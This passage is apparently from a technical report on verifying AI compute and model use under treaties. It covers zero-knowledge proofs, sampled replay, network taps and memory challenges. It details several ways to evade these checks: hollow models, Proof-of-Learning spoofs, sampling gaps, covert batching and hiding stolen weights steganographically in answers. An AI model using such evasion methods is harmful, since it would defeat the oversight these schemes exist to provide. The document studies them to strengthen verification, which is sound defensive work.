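| One fine-tuning step, 2,048 tokens | 7 billion parameters | 253 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
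| One fine-tuning step, 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 327 seconds | Xia and colleagues |

The second row shows a longer time than the first despite the smaller model, but Xia and colleagues used a reworked version of the zkLLM code and a different version of the A100, and they do not present the result as a replication. Their comparison with ordinary computation on the same machine is more informative. Proving a layer at this input length took 249 times as long as running it. For the fine-tuning step on the smaller model, the ratio was about 11,100.

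AI chips are fast because they multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas many proof systems work with numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fit on one 80-gigabyte card only because the software handled the layers one at a time. Xia and colleagues tried tuning the zkLLM code, but four successive changes reduced proving time only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds per layer.

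A company called Attestable claims a speed of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. That would be about twenty times faster per token than zkLLM, with a model more than twice as large. But *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of the claim by the consultancy noze, found that outsiders could not rerun the benchmarks as of 12 August 2026. Attestable had not named its proof system, so nobody could review its soundness.

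If proving inference is 250 times slower than running it, the data centre in the running example would need 2.5 million more GPUs to prove all its inference as fast as it ran. The operator could commit to everything and prove only a random sample, but proving even one log entry in a thousand would add a quarter to the computing needed for the declared work. Proving one entry in 25,000 would add only 1%, but the verifier's chance of missing the violation with 5,000 false entries would rise from 0.7% to about 82%. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B" for evaluating the recorded evidence if they mature, but for now prefers to evaluate it on isolated machines.

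### Proofs of training

A proof of training lets a company show that it trained a committed model correctly on a committed dataset (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*). According to *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), existing protocols do this by following the whole process from the data and a random seed to the final model. Each training step includes a run through the network, a backward pass that calculates how each weight should change, and an update to the weights.

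Early results covered small networks. University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* reports a proving time of about a minute per update for networks with 10 million parameters. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Abbaszadeh and colleagues' system took about 15 minutes per iteration on VGG-11, an image-recognition network. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the verification algorithm effectively contains it.

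*zkLLMPoT* describes a proof that takes less computation because it leaves out the training process. The company commits to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and proves that the checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations of one 512-token test took 131 seconds, regardless of the number of training steps. This might be useful to an auditor who wants evidence of what a model can do, but it would not help enforce a limit on training compute, because a model trained with ten times the permitted compute could pass the same test.

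Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to verify the training run itself. Before training, the company commits to its initial weights, its dataset and a private description of the procedure. During training, its GPUs compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. When an auditor challenges a step, the company reloads the stored weights, reruns the step on its GPUs and passes the intermediate values to a proof program. The program checks that these values match the earlier roots and recomputes a random selection of the values.

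This takes much less computing power than putting the entire computation inside the proof. If the auditor checked 4,605 randomly chosen values, the chance of missing an alteration that affected 1% of all the values would be about 10^-20. But if the company changed only one value in 10,000, the same sample would catch it only about 37% of the time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their protocol would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. They also estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, or mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. Neither the overhead nor the 36-month figure comes from a working system. Of the thirteen open problems they list, they consider the riskiest to be proving backpropagation (the backward pass) for a model with at least a million parameters,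 because failure there would force them to redesign the protocol. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof, which must refer to proofs of the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, since their paper cites fixed-point proofs for much larger networks. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token.

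### Mathematics and random challenges

These proofs don't depend on a vendor's key, but a mathematical advance could undermine them. zkLLM's commitments are binding only if nobody can solve the discrete logarithm problem on a suitable elliptic curve. Someone with a large quantum computer could solve it and open an old commitment to show weights other than those originally committed. Commitments based on hash functions are probably safe from this attack. When Xia and colleagues tested a system with hash-based commitments on one block of a language model, its proofs were about seven times larger but took a third less time to produce, though the system also used a different number field.

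Some commitment schemes need a trusted setup, in which someone generates the public parameters from a secret number and must then destroy that number. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Rival states could generate the parameters together, so that a forger would need every participant's secret contribution. Alternatively, they could choose a scheme without a trusted setup, such as zkLLM's.

Sumcheck also requires challenges that the prover cannot predict. If the verifier takes part in the proof, it can choose them. To let anyone check a proof later, designers usually replace the verifier with a hash function. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next challenge. This substitution is the Fiat–Shamir transform, and its standard security argument treats the hash function's outputs as truly random.

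In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that this argument can fail for a widely studied protocol in the same family as most provers for large language models. For any hash function, they could construct a circuit and an accepted proof of a false statement about it. They could also convert an ordinary circuit into another that computes the same function but lets them "prove" any output they chose.

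The attack needs a circuit that computes the hash function, and running a language model does not require this. The verifier can protect itself by writing or inspecting the circuit, and by choosing a hash function too complex for the circuit to evaluate. Accepting a circuit designed by the prover after testing only that it gives the right answers would be unwise. Two rival states could avoid the problem altogether by having the verifier send its own random challenges, but other parties to the treaty would then have to trust the verifier's report of the result.

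### Circuit, code and arithmetic

A sound proof system guarantees only that the equations in the circuit hold. If a programmer leaves out an equation, a dishonest prover can exploit the omission and still produce a valid proof.

Xia and colleagues found such a gap in their reworked zkLLM code. When they fed each version damaged data, the verifier correctly rejected shortened inputs, corrupted intermediate values and shortened weight files. But when they changed only the values of the weights, the proof still passed, because the code did not tie those values to the claim. A customer using that software would have had no assurance about which model had answered. The fault was in the code, not the underlying mathematics, so adding the missing check fixes it, and standard tests should include altered weights. The verifier does not need to trust the prover's software, but it must trust the circuit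 and its own checking program. States could each write a separate checking program from a shared specification and compare the results.

The circuit must also describe the computation that the chips perform. Most systems prove a version of the model that uses rounded whole numbers, while GPUs normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the order of operations. The two versions can give slightly different answers, so a valid proof may describe a calculation close but not identical to the one that served the customer.

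One remedy is to run the model itself in whole numbers. Xia and colleagues cite evidence that 12-bit whole numbers closely preserve the output of small language models, but consider it an open question whether such formats are accurate enough for training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead write the rules of floating-point rounding into the circuit, which takes about 90 equations for each multiply-and-add operation. Their method also requires the GPUs to produce identical results on every run, which slows training.

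### The hollow model

A verifier can draw the wrong conclusion about how much computing took place even when the proof is valid, the code correct and the arithmetic exact. Gong and colleagues demonstrated this with what they call a hollow model. The provider declares a large architecture but chooses private weights that make much of it do nothing. It can then answer customers by running only a small model inside the large one. The answers are exactly what the declared architecture would produce with the committed weights, so everything the proof covers is true.

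In the experiment, the provider declared a model with 12 layers and a width of 1,024 but served customers with one that had 6 layers and a width of 512. An honest model of the declared size took 3.1 times as long to generate each token. The hollow version produced the same outputs as the small model, and the verifier's software accepted its proofs, which were the same size as the honest large model's. The models were tiny and ran on a workstation, but the construction does not depend on model size.

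Gong and colleagues are mainly concerned with customers who pay for a larger model than they receive. A regulator or treaty inspector would face a different problem, because the declaration would overstate how much computing the job needed. If the verifier used the declared architecture to calculate how busy the chips must have been, a provider with these savings could free about two thirds of that time for covert compute. Kimpson and colleagues cite the finding as a reason not to rely on proofs of inference to measure compute.

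The attack is hard to prevent. The provider could prove that its weight matrices are not full of zeros, but this would require more computation, and Gong and colleagues expect that an attacker could find other weights that passed the test and saved as much work. They suggest that an auditor could switch off parts of the model to see whether its answers changed, or give it unusually hard prompts, which would make cheating riskier without ruling it out. Another of their suggestions is to run the model in a TEE, but that brings back the need to trust the chip vendor. The attack applies to models with private weights. An inspector who could examine the weights on a secure machine might easily spot the padding, but the operator would have to reveal the weights, which the proof was meant to keep secret.

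### Other work on the same machine

Even with a perfect proof and a model that is not hollow, the verifier learns only that certain numbers satisfy certain equations. The proof does not identify the chip or building where the computation ran. The operator could run the declared inference in one data centre, generate the proof in another, and use the remaining capacity of both for undeclared work.

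In part of their proposal, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues try to connect the proof to a real machine. After the company has committed to its procedure, the auditor picks random training examples, and the company must run one full step on them and prove the result. Because the company cannot prepare the answer in advance, somebody must run the step after the challenge arrives. But a different cluster could run it, and the challenge does not show what else the inspected cluster was doing at the time.

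The same proposal includes a running total of the operations in a training run, with a proof at each step that the total remains below a declared limit:

*F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t ≤ limit*

This would let a regulator enforce a compute threshold on the declared run without seeing the model. But if the company trains a second model alongside it and makes no commitments for that model, the total won't include any of the second run's operations.

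The room for such a run can be large. Kimpson and colleagues express the limit that the machine's capacity places on covert work as

*covert compute ≤ γ × (1 − h) × capacity*

where *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work needs, capacity is counted in the number format of the declared work, and *γ* is how much faster the chip runs in the format of the covert work. Suppose the declared work takes half the available time in a 16-bit format. On an A100, 8-bit operations run twice as fast, so the other half leaves room for as many hidden operations as the chip could have performed in the whole period at 16 bits. The operator could prove every declared calculation flawlessly and this number would not change. To reduce it, the verifier needs evidence about what the machine did with the rest of its time, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accordingly add a device on the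 network cables that the auditor owns.

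## Re-running a sample of the declared work

Running a request again takes about as much computing as the first run, and often less. Re-running one in every thousand entries from the log of the 10,000-GPU data centre would add about 0.1% to the computing needed for the declared work, while proving the same entries would add a quarter. But the machine repeating the work needs the weights and the customers' data, which a zero-knowledge proof would keep hidden.

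### Commit, challenge, replay

As the work runs, the operator gives the verifier hash commitments to its records. The record of a request contains the prompt, the answer, the model version and the settings needed to repeat the run. Later, the verifier picks some of the commitments at random, and the operator hands over the matching records. A replay machine checks each record against its hash, runs the model on the recorded prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer.

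In Cankaya's design, an operator fails the check outright if it cannot produce a record matching its commitment. If the record matches but the replay does not reproduce it, the result is harder to judge, because the operator may have run something else or misreported the settings, but a technical fault could also cause the mismatch.

Replay is faster than the original generation because the machine already has the answer. It can feed the prompt and the recorded answer through the model together and get the model's prediction for every position in a single pass, instead of generating the tokens one by one. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that this processes tokens three to five times faster.

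The words of an answer reveal little about how the operator computed it, so the operator can also record a hash of some intermediate values. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests hashing the values in the model's last layer at the last token of a long text. Almost any change earlier in the computation would alter these values.

### How many records to check

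Suppose that a share *p* of the records is false. A record chosen at random is honest with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent choices all land on honest records with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The verifier therefore finds at least one false record with probability

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks find one with 95% probability, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

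The formula does not depend on the size of the log, so 300 checks work as well on 100 million records as on 100,000 if the same share is false. Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would occupy about three server CPUs for a day. Reproducing a GPU's exact rounding on those CPUs would multiply the work by at least ten, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the computing that a large inference business does.

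However, the amount of cheating a prover needs may not depend on the size of the log. If it can do its forbidden work behind 5,000 false records in a log of 100 million, only 0.005% of the log is false. Checking 3,000 records would then have a 14% chance of finding a false one, and reaching 95% would take about 60,000 checks. The verifier should also choose records in proportion to the computing they claim, because otherwise the prover could put all its cheating into a few very large records.

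The formula also assumes that the prover cannot predict the sample. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) lists this among its trust assumptions, because an attacker who knew which records the verifier would check could cheat on the others. Customers can break the assumption by accident. The easiest way to test a provider is to request answers in which the model always picks its most likely token, since these involve no randomness. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

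The check must also detect every false record it examines. If it detects only one in ten, 300 checks of a log with 1% false records have a 26% chance of finding at least one, instead of 95%. If the prover can falsify records in a way that always passes, extra checks don't help. For example, a replay would perfectly reproduce a hollow model's answers. The replay machine holds the model's weights, however, so it could also scan them for padding.

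Finally, the cheating has to be in the log, because covert compute leaves no entry to replay.

### Why honest replays differ

Computers round the result of each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

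A GPU splits long sums among many parallel circuits. The order in which it combines their results affects rounding, and depends on the chip's design and on the kernel, the small program that carries out the operation. The software chooses kernels partly by batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together, which changes with demand. A request that first ran beside seven others may run alone during the replay, with slightly different rounding. If two tokens were almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model chooses and everything it writes afterwards.

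Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a smaller test in which four of 20 repeated GPU runs on the same input differed from the first run. A verifier that demanded identical answers without controlling the conditions that cause this variation would accuse honest operators.

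### Allowing for differences

One solution is to measure how much honest runs differ and flag only larger differences. Karvonen and colleagues do this with a method called Token-DiFR. Many inference programs choose each token by giving every candidate a score, adding random noise generated from a number called a seed, and taking the highest total. A verifier that knows the seed can generate the same noise. It then calculates

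*margin = highest total in the replay − total of the recorded token in the replay*

If the replay gives "cat" a total of 7.31 and "dog" 7.30, a recorded "dog" has a margin of 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. A recorded "fish" with a total of 4.10 has a margin of 3.21, which is suspicious. The verifier averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs. With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

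The tests covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, in nine configurations each, with about a million tokens collected per configuration. The honest configurations used different GPUs and software. The others contained deliberate faults, such as weights rounded to 4 bits, which would let a provider use less computing while charging for the full model. The table shows how many tokens the method needed to separate faulty from honest runs almost perfectly. The analysis focused on false-alarm rates up to 1%.

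| Fault | Two 8-billion-parameter models | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 tokens | A few thousand tokens |
| Stored attention values rounded to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | Reliably detected |
| Slightly more random choice of tokens | At most a few thousand tokens | Not reliably detected |

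The larger model's honest runs varied more between GPU types, which hid the smallest fault. One honest software package differed from the rest by about as much as the 8-bit fault did, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison for that model. When the verifier used the same GPUs and software as the provider, the method detected every fault within a few thousand tokens.

A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed intermediate values and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. These values show that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it, because a provider could write any answer, run it through the right model and record genuine values.

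Rinberg and colleagues apply the same idea to the theft of model weights. They consider an attacker who has taken over an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. If the verifier would accept two different tokens at some position, the attacker can send one bit by choosing between them, or two bits if four tokens are acceptable. Adding up the bits over all positions gives an upper limit on the leak, whatever encoding the attacker uses.

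They generated answers to 500 prompts with four models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the 30-billion-parameter model, they estimate that their check cuts the possible leak to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. Stealing one terabyte would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%, a hundredfold difference in the number of false alarms to investigate. The leak estimate comes from ordinary prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts with more close choices.

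Any such allowance also covers cheating that changes the answers no more than honest rounding does. Suppose the data centre declares that a GPU handled eight requests at a time, but it actually handled 16, half of them covert. The extra requests change the declared answers only through rounding, which the verifier has agreed to tolerate. Cankaya measured this by recording runs on one generation of GPU and replaying them on another. Switching between two 4-bit formats produced a difference more than 20 times as large as the difference between the GPU generations. Changing the batch size made no detectable difference.

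### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya instead proposes removing the need for an allowance. He argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from unrecorded conditions. In his tests, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when he fixed the chip model, the weights, the software versions, the way the model was split across GPUs and the batch size. On each of seven GPU products, all ten runs gave the same result. Two versions of the A100 matched each other, as did the H100 and H200, but results differed between most chip generations.

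The exceptions were kernels that use atomic additions, in which parallel circuits add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found these only in some software for models with weights rounded to whole numbers. An operator could avoid such kernels and record one extra number per pass, the batch size. Any mismatch would then mean a false record or a fault.

The verifier would not need the same GPUs either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary CPUs that imitates each rounding step of four NVIDIA chips. For an attention block of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it matched the GPU on all 71 million values compared. It also reproduced complete passes through the model on an A100. On the H100, it failed on one operation when processing a 100-token text. NVIDIA's library used a proprietary kernel for that operation, which the program did not model. Cankaya has not tried the program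 on other makers' chips or on the mixture-of-experts models that many leading companies use, though he expects the method to extend to both.

Exact replay does not always expose a hidden request. With texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stopped affecting the results of prompt processing. During text generation, neighbouring batch sizes such as four and five sometimes gave identical results. The contents of the other requests in the batch never affected the result, so an operator could report the correct batch size and lie about what was in the batch. To prevent this, the verifier would have to demand and check records for every request in the batch.

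The faster method of replaying a whole answer in one pass has a similar weakness, because it could not detect the batch size used to generate the answer. A verifier that wants to know the batch size has to repeat the slower token-by-token process.

Other developers make the computation independent of these conditions. Some kernels give the same result for any batch size. One set reduced throughput by about 20%, while the Chinese company DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its own. These kernels make replay easier, but they also remove the trace that extra requests would otherwise leave in the results, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels that preserve it. Whole-number arithmetic avoids rounding differences because the order of additions does not matter. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on two types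 of processor, but does not claim to match the speed of optimised floating-point software.

### Replaying training

Jia and colleagues proposed a replay check for training in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The company saves checkpoints during training and records the data it used between them. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next checkpoint and measures how far the resulting weights are from the recorded ones. It accepts the record if the distance is below a threshold, which allows for rounding differences.

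A dishonest company would want a spoof, a record that passes but takes less computing to produce than honest training. With a spoof, it could claim to have spent months on a permitted model while using most of its chips for something else. Zhang and colleagues showed how to produce a spoof in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), five months after the original proposal. Their attacker already has the finished weights, trains a model for only a few steps, and then alters the training data slightly so that one further step lands close to the finished weights. A verifier who repeats that step on the altered data gets the recorded result.

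Random sampling would probably miss such a step. A verifier that replayed a random 1% of 864,000 steps would have a 1% chance of picking the one suspicious step. Jia and colleagues' scheme therefore checks the largest changes in the weights first. This catches a company that joins two unrelated records, but Zhang and colleagues' altered data makes the large step look legitimate. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examined why spoofs like this exist and found the scheme weaker than the first attacks had suggested.

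Later work addresses parts of the problem. *Verde* (2025) fixes the order of floating-point operations so that different machines can reproduce training exactly, which removes the need for a threshold. Training a Llama model with a billion parameters this way took 1.6 times as long. With an earlier method, training GPT-2 took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, but the method had to store 18 megabytes of rounding decisions for every training step. *Verde* also gives the same job to several providers. If their results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and repeats only that. This works if at least one provider is honest, but a state or company with a secret model may not want to give it to any of them.

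Exact replay alone would not expose altered data, since a company could record whatever weights the altered step produced. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose making the company commit to its data and starting weights before training. This is more useful because an attacker that needs the finished weights to design the data would have to train the model in secret first. How to test for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution is still an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

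Cankaya did not test training. Some common training kernels use atomic additions, although DeepSeek and others already use reproducible alternatives because they make training more stable and easier to debug. The computing needed for replay looks manageable. If each step of a run on 10,000 GPUs takes ten seconds, a cluster of 100 GPUs could repeat a step in about 17 minutes. This assumes that the cluster has enough memory and can preserve the original order of additions. Over 100 days it could replay about 8,600 steps, which is enough to detect false records if they make up 0.1% of the run, but not enough to detect the single altered step of a spoof.

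### Who owns the replay machine

A customer who uses an open-weight model can replay its own requests on any machine it trusts, but this is impossible with a closed model because the customer does not have the weights. Replaying requests would be useful even if the provider were not cheating deliberately. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests in which some companies serving the Kimi K2 model scored only 61% to 72% for similarity to a reference version.

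In Rinberg and colleagues' scheme, the AI company itself is the verifier, replaying a sample of its own traffic on an isolated server to find out whether an intruder has taken over its main servers. The company has to protect the isolated server from the same intruder, perhaps by disconnecting it from most of the network or by using a copy of the software from before the break-in. Under a treaty, the company would be the party being checked, and this arrangement would give it control of the evidence.

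Neither rival state could accept re-running the work on a machine that the other controlled, because the prover could make its machine approve every record and the verifier could use its machine to steal the model weights. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides secure physically. Cankaya wants at least three clusters inside the prover's data centre, possibly as small as one rack each. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. All the clusters receive the same records, and no result leaves the room unless all three agree.

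Even a state's own cluster may contain foreign-made chips, because few countries can produce fast AI processors. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into two parts. The executor is an ordinary AI server that repeats the work quickly but that nobody has to trust. The comparer, which he calls the instructor, is a much simpler device, such as a small programmable chip, that its owner can inspect thoroughly. It sends the executor the recorded inputs but not the recorded result, then checks whether the executor's result matches the recorded one.

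Withholding the claimed answer prevents a compromised executor from copying it. If the record is honest, the obvious way for the executor to get the right result is then to do the computation. However, the prover writes the inputs and might hide the answer in them, so the comparer should pass on only what the computation needs.

An executor could also cheat without receiving any hint. Suppose the prover secretly ran a smaller model than it declared, and the executor's manufacturer had built in the same substitution. Both would produce the same wrong answer, and the comparer would accept it. Cankaya's other clusters are the main protection against this, provided their chips and software come from suppliers that have not made the same change.

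## Network taps and memory challenges

A replay can test only the work that the operator recorded, but a network tap gives the verifier a record that the operator did not write. Accelerators (GPUs and similar AI chips) are of little use unless data reaches them and results leave them, and nearly all of this traffic travels over cables. If the verifier holds a fingerprint of everything that crossed those cables, the operator must later explain the traffic with declared work. The operator could still run covert work but would have trouble getting the results out.

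### Where a tap can sit

Network engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south, and traffic between machines inside it east-west. North-south links carry customers' prompts, the model's answers and administrators' commands. East-west traffic runs over two networks. The storage network carries datasets and weights to the machines and saved checkpoints back. Accelerators use the compute network to exchange intermediate results of shared calculations.

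North-south traffic is surprisingly light. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, considers a unit of 256 NVIDIA GPUs that generates 385,000 tokens per second at full load. Each token leaves in its own message of about 250 bytes, nearly all of it packaging:

*385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second ≈ 0.77 gigabits per second*

At that rate, the 10,000-GPU data centre would send out about 30 gigabits per second, which fits on a single 100-gigabit link. Cankaya estimates that taps on the east-west links would have to handle far more data and cost more.

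| Links tapped | What the traffic reveals | Hardware cost, as a share of the data centre's cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-south | Prompts, answers and commands | About 0.01% | Messages hidden in ordinary traffic |
| Storage network | Which weights and datasets the machines load, and when they save checkpoints | 0.3% to 0.5% | Loss of light in optical splitters |
| Compute network, optical links | Samples of the numbers that accelerators exchange | 0.2% to 1.5% | Volume of data, and loss of light |
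| Compute network, copper links | The same, for smaller groups of accelerators | No figure | Chip makers would have to cooperate |

The compute network carries too much data to store, so a tap there would record random samples. These samples would identify a computation almost uniquely, and a prover could hardly run a large secret job across the tapped links without leaving traces in the samples. But the tap would miss work that stays within a smaller group of machines and never crosses those links. Google connects more than 9,000 of its own accelerators into one pod, so taps between pods could miss an entire frontier training run.

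On optical links, a splitter diverts part of the light into a second fibre. It needs no power and doesn't delay the signal, but an even split halves the light reaching the intended receiver, a loss of 3 decibels. Corning, which makes such splitters, tested its own at 400 gigabits per second and advises designers to allow for losses from the connectors on a real route. A single connector can remove another 0.25 to 0.60 decibels, or about 6% to 13% of the remaining light. It is not yet known whether splitters work reliably at 53 to 112 billion symbols per second, the range that matters for current links. Cankaya reports that the engineering firm Amodo is working on this question. Some shorter links use multimode fibre, for which no suitable amplifier exists, so the operator would first have to replace the equipment that sends and receives the light.

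Nobody can passively split a signal on a copper wire. The switch maker could instead build a copying port into its chips, or retimer makers could add one to theirs. Retimers clean up a signal partway along a wire, and each currently adds about 60 nanoseconds of delay. Cankaya expects either approach to be expensive and to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin. The problem is growing because each new generation of racks connects more accelerators by copper.

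A verifier could also restrict the links between groups of chips instead of recording their traffic. Large training runs need much faster connections than inference does, so a cap on bandwidth could block training and leave inference working. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated the two, and Amodo has built a prototype for individual server trays. A cap doesn't show which model is running, so it suits a ban on training better than a rule about which models a company may offer.

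### One request through the tap

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap for north-south links that sends the verifier only hashes. If a customer of the 10,000-GPU data centre asks a model to summarise a contract, the request arrives encrypted, and a gateway in the building decrypts it before it passes through the tap on its way to a server.

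Network data travels in packets. Each has a header, which holds addresses and other delivery details, and a payload, which here holds the customer's text. The tap hashes the payloads of several packets at a time, without interpreting their contents, so one hash may cover the end of the contract and the beginning of a software update. As the server generates the summary, the tokens pass back through the tap, which hashes them too.

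The tap sends the hashes to both parties over a separate fibre. Each party records the arrival times itself, because a timestamp from the tap could carry hidden information in its last digits. The operator stores the underlying data and keeps a manifest of which hashes belong to which declared jobs. At full load this data centre would send out about 325 terabytes a day, although the repetitive packaging would compress well. Cankaya thinks operators could technically keep inference traffic indefinitely, where the law allows it.

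Months later, the verifier might pick the stretch of hashes that includes the contract. The operator must then give data matching every hash in that stretch to the guarded replay clusters. The verifier never sees the contract and learns only whether the data matched the hashes and whether declared work explained the data.

### What the prover can check

A government would be reluctant to let a rival's device read all its companies' traffic, so the prover needs to confirm that nothing but hashes gets out. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, an optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover an exact copy of what the verifier receives. The prover hashes its own record of the traffic and compares the results with that copy. An extra or incorrect hash would show that the tap was sending something it shouldn't. Both sides have to trust the splitter, but not each other's chips. The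 simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope.

A dishonest tap could still send correct hashes and hide a message in their timing or in slight variations of the light. The prover therefore passes the hashes through its own device, which converts the light to an electrical signal, then back to light, and sends it on at times the prover controls. Since the prover might use this device to alter the hashes, another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's equipment, which checks that the hashes haven't changed.

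The prover could cheat in the other direction by hiding covert results in packet headers, where some fields can take almost any value. The tap overwrites those fields with random numbers. But whoever chose the random numbers could use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them together. Each side's device commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the tap combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree:

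*0110 ⊕ 1010 = 1100*

Because neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, neither can steer the result.

A small leak remains, because a device can pass one bit each time it deliberately produces a wrong result. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on a quota of faults and investigate any device that exceeds it. Since the hashes are bare, the groups of packets must also be too varied for the verifier to guess.

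### Devices sealed in with the accelerator

Monitoring could also move closer to the chips. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, which are open and auditable mechanisms added to AI accelerators. They would check the accelerator's work against agreed rules. They could also enforce those rules, for example by stopping a training run at a declared limit, whereas a tap only records evidence for later.

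Designers can add modules to existing servers. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a programmable module that starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs power readings, along with a network card that restricts and records traffic. Designers can also seal accelerators in tamper-resistant enclosures. Cankaya and colleagues mention a third option, a small chip in the accelerator's memory that monitors everything the accelerator reads and writes.

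The memory chip would give the most detailed view but requires new accelerators, because the connections between an accelerator and its fast memory lie inside the chip package, where technicians cannot add a device. Manufacturers would need years to design and produce these accelerators, and operators would then have to replace the machines they already own.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on the rule. A verifier that wants reliable evidence about past work needs enclosures that show signs of tampering, so that nobody could open many of them unnoticed. If the device must also prevent future violations, evidence of tampering comes too late, so the enclosure needs a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before an intruder can extract its keys or bypass the rules. A false trigger would destroy a working accelerator, which operators would find hard to accept across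 thousands of machines.

Both parties must trust the chips in all these devices, and hidden changes to the silicon are as hard to rule out here as in attestation. According to Cankaya, researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He thinks the field should put little effort into shared processors and instead let each side check the other's equipment.

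### Challenging the memory

Network taps record the data sent between machines, and a memory challenge tests what a machine has stored. The verifier has the machine fill its memory with unpredictable data, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations within a time limit. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that answers correctly has no room left for anything else, such as the partly trained weights of a secret model. To resume a covert training run, the operator would have to reload the weights through a tapped link.

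The operator could try to cheat by storing the random data on another server and fetching it when asked. The time limit is meant to prevent this. According to Cankaya, reading a server's own memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes about 1 to 2 microseconds. Response times on a well-tuned connection normally vary by tens to the low hundreds of nanoseconds, so he estimates that the extra delay would be about ten times this variation.

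That margin was calculated from published component speeds. As of mid-2026, Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a timing probe on a network could tell one server's memory from another's. Most earlier schemes of this kind put the probe next to the memory, for instance in the same computer. Every switch between the probe and the server can add delay and variation, and nobody has measured how quickly this shrinks the margin.

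Researchers have tested the filling step. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and on a server with H200 GPUs. Sending 500 terabytes of random data to fill a whole rack would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link, so Amodo has the machine generate the data from a short seed. The value for each location *n* is a hash that depends on values calculated earlier:

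*L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))*

This gives the operator another way to cheat, which is to discard some values and recalculate them when the verifier asks. Amodo therefore keeps only values that are slow to recalculate and requires that

*q < γ*

where *q* is the number of hashes a cheat could compute within the time limit and *γ* is the minimum number needed to recover a discarded value. With a limit of one millisecond and a processor that computes 40.9 million hashes per second, *q* is 40,900. Amodo set *γ* to 65,536 for this memory. By the same criterion, a prover with a hidden circuit a little more than 1.6 times as fast as the processor could pass without storing the data.

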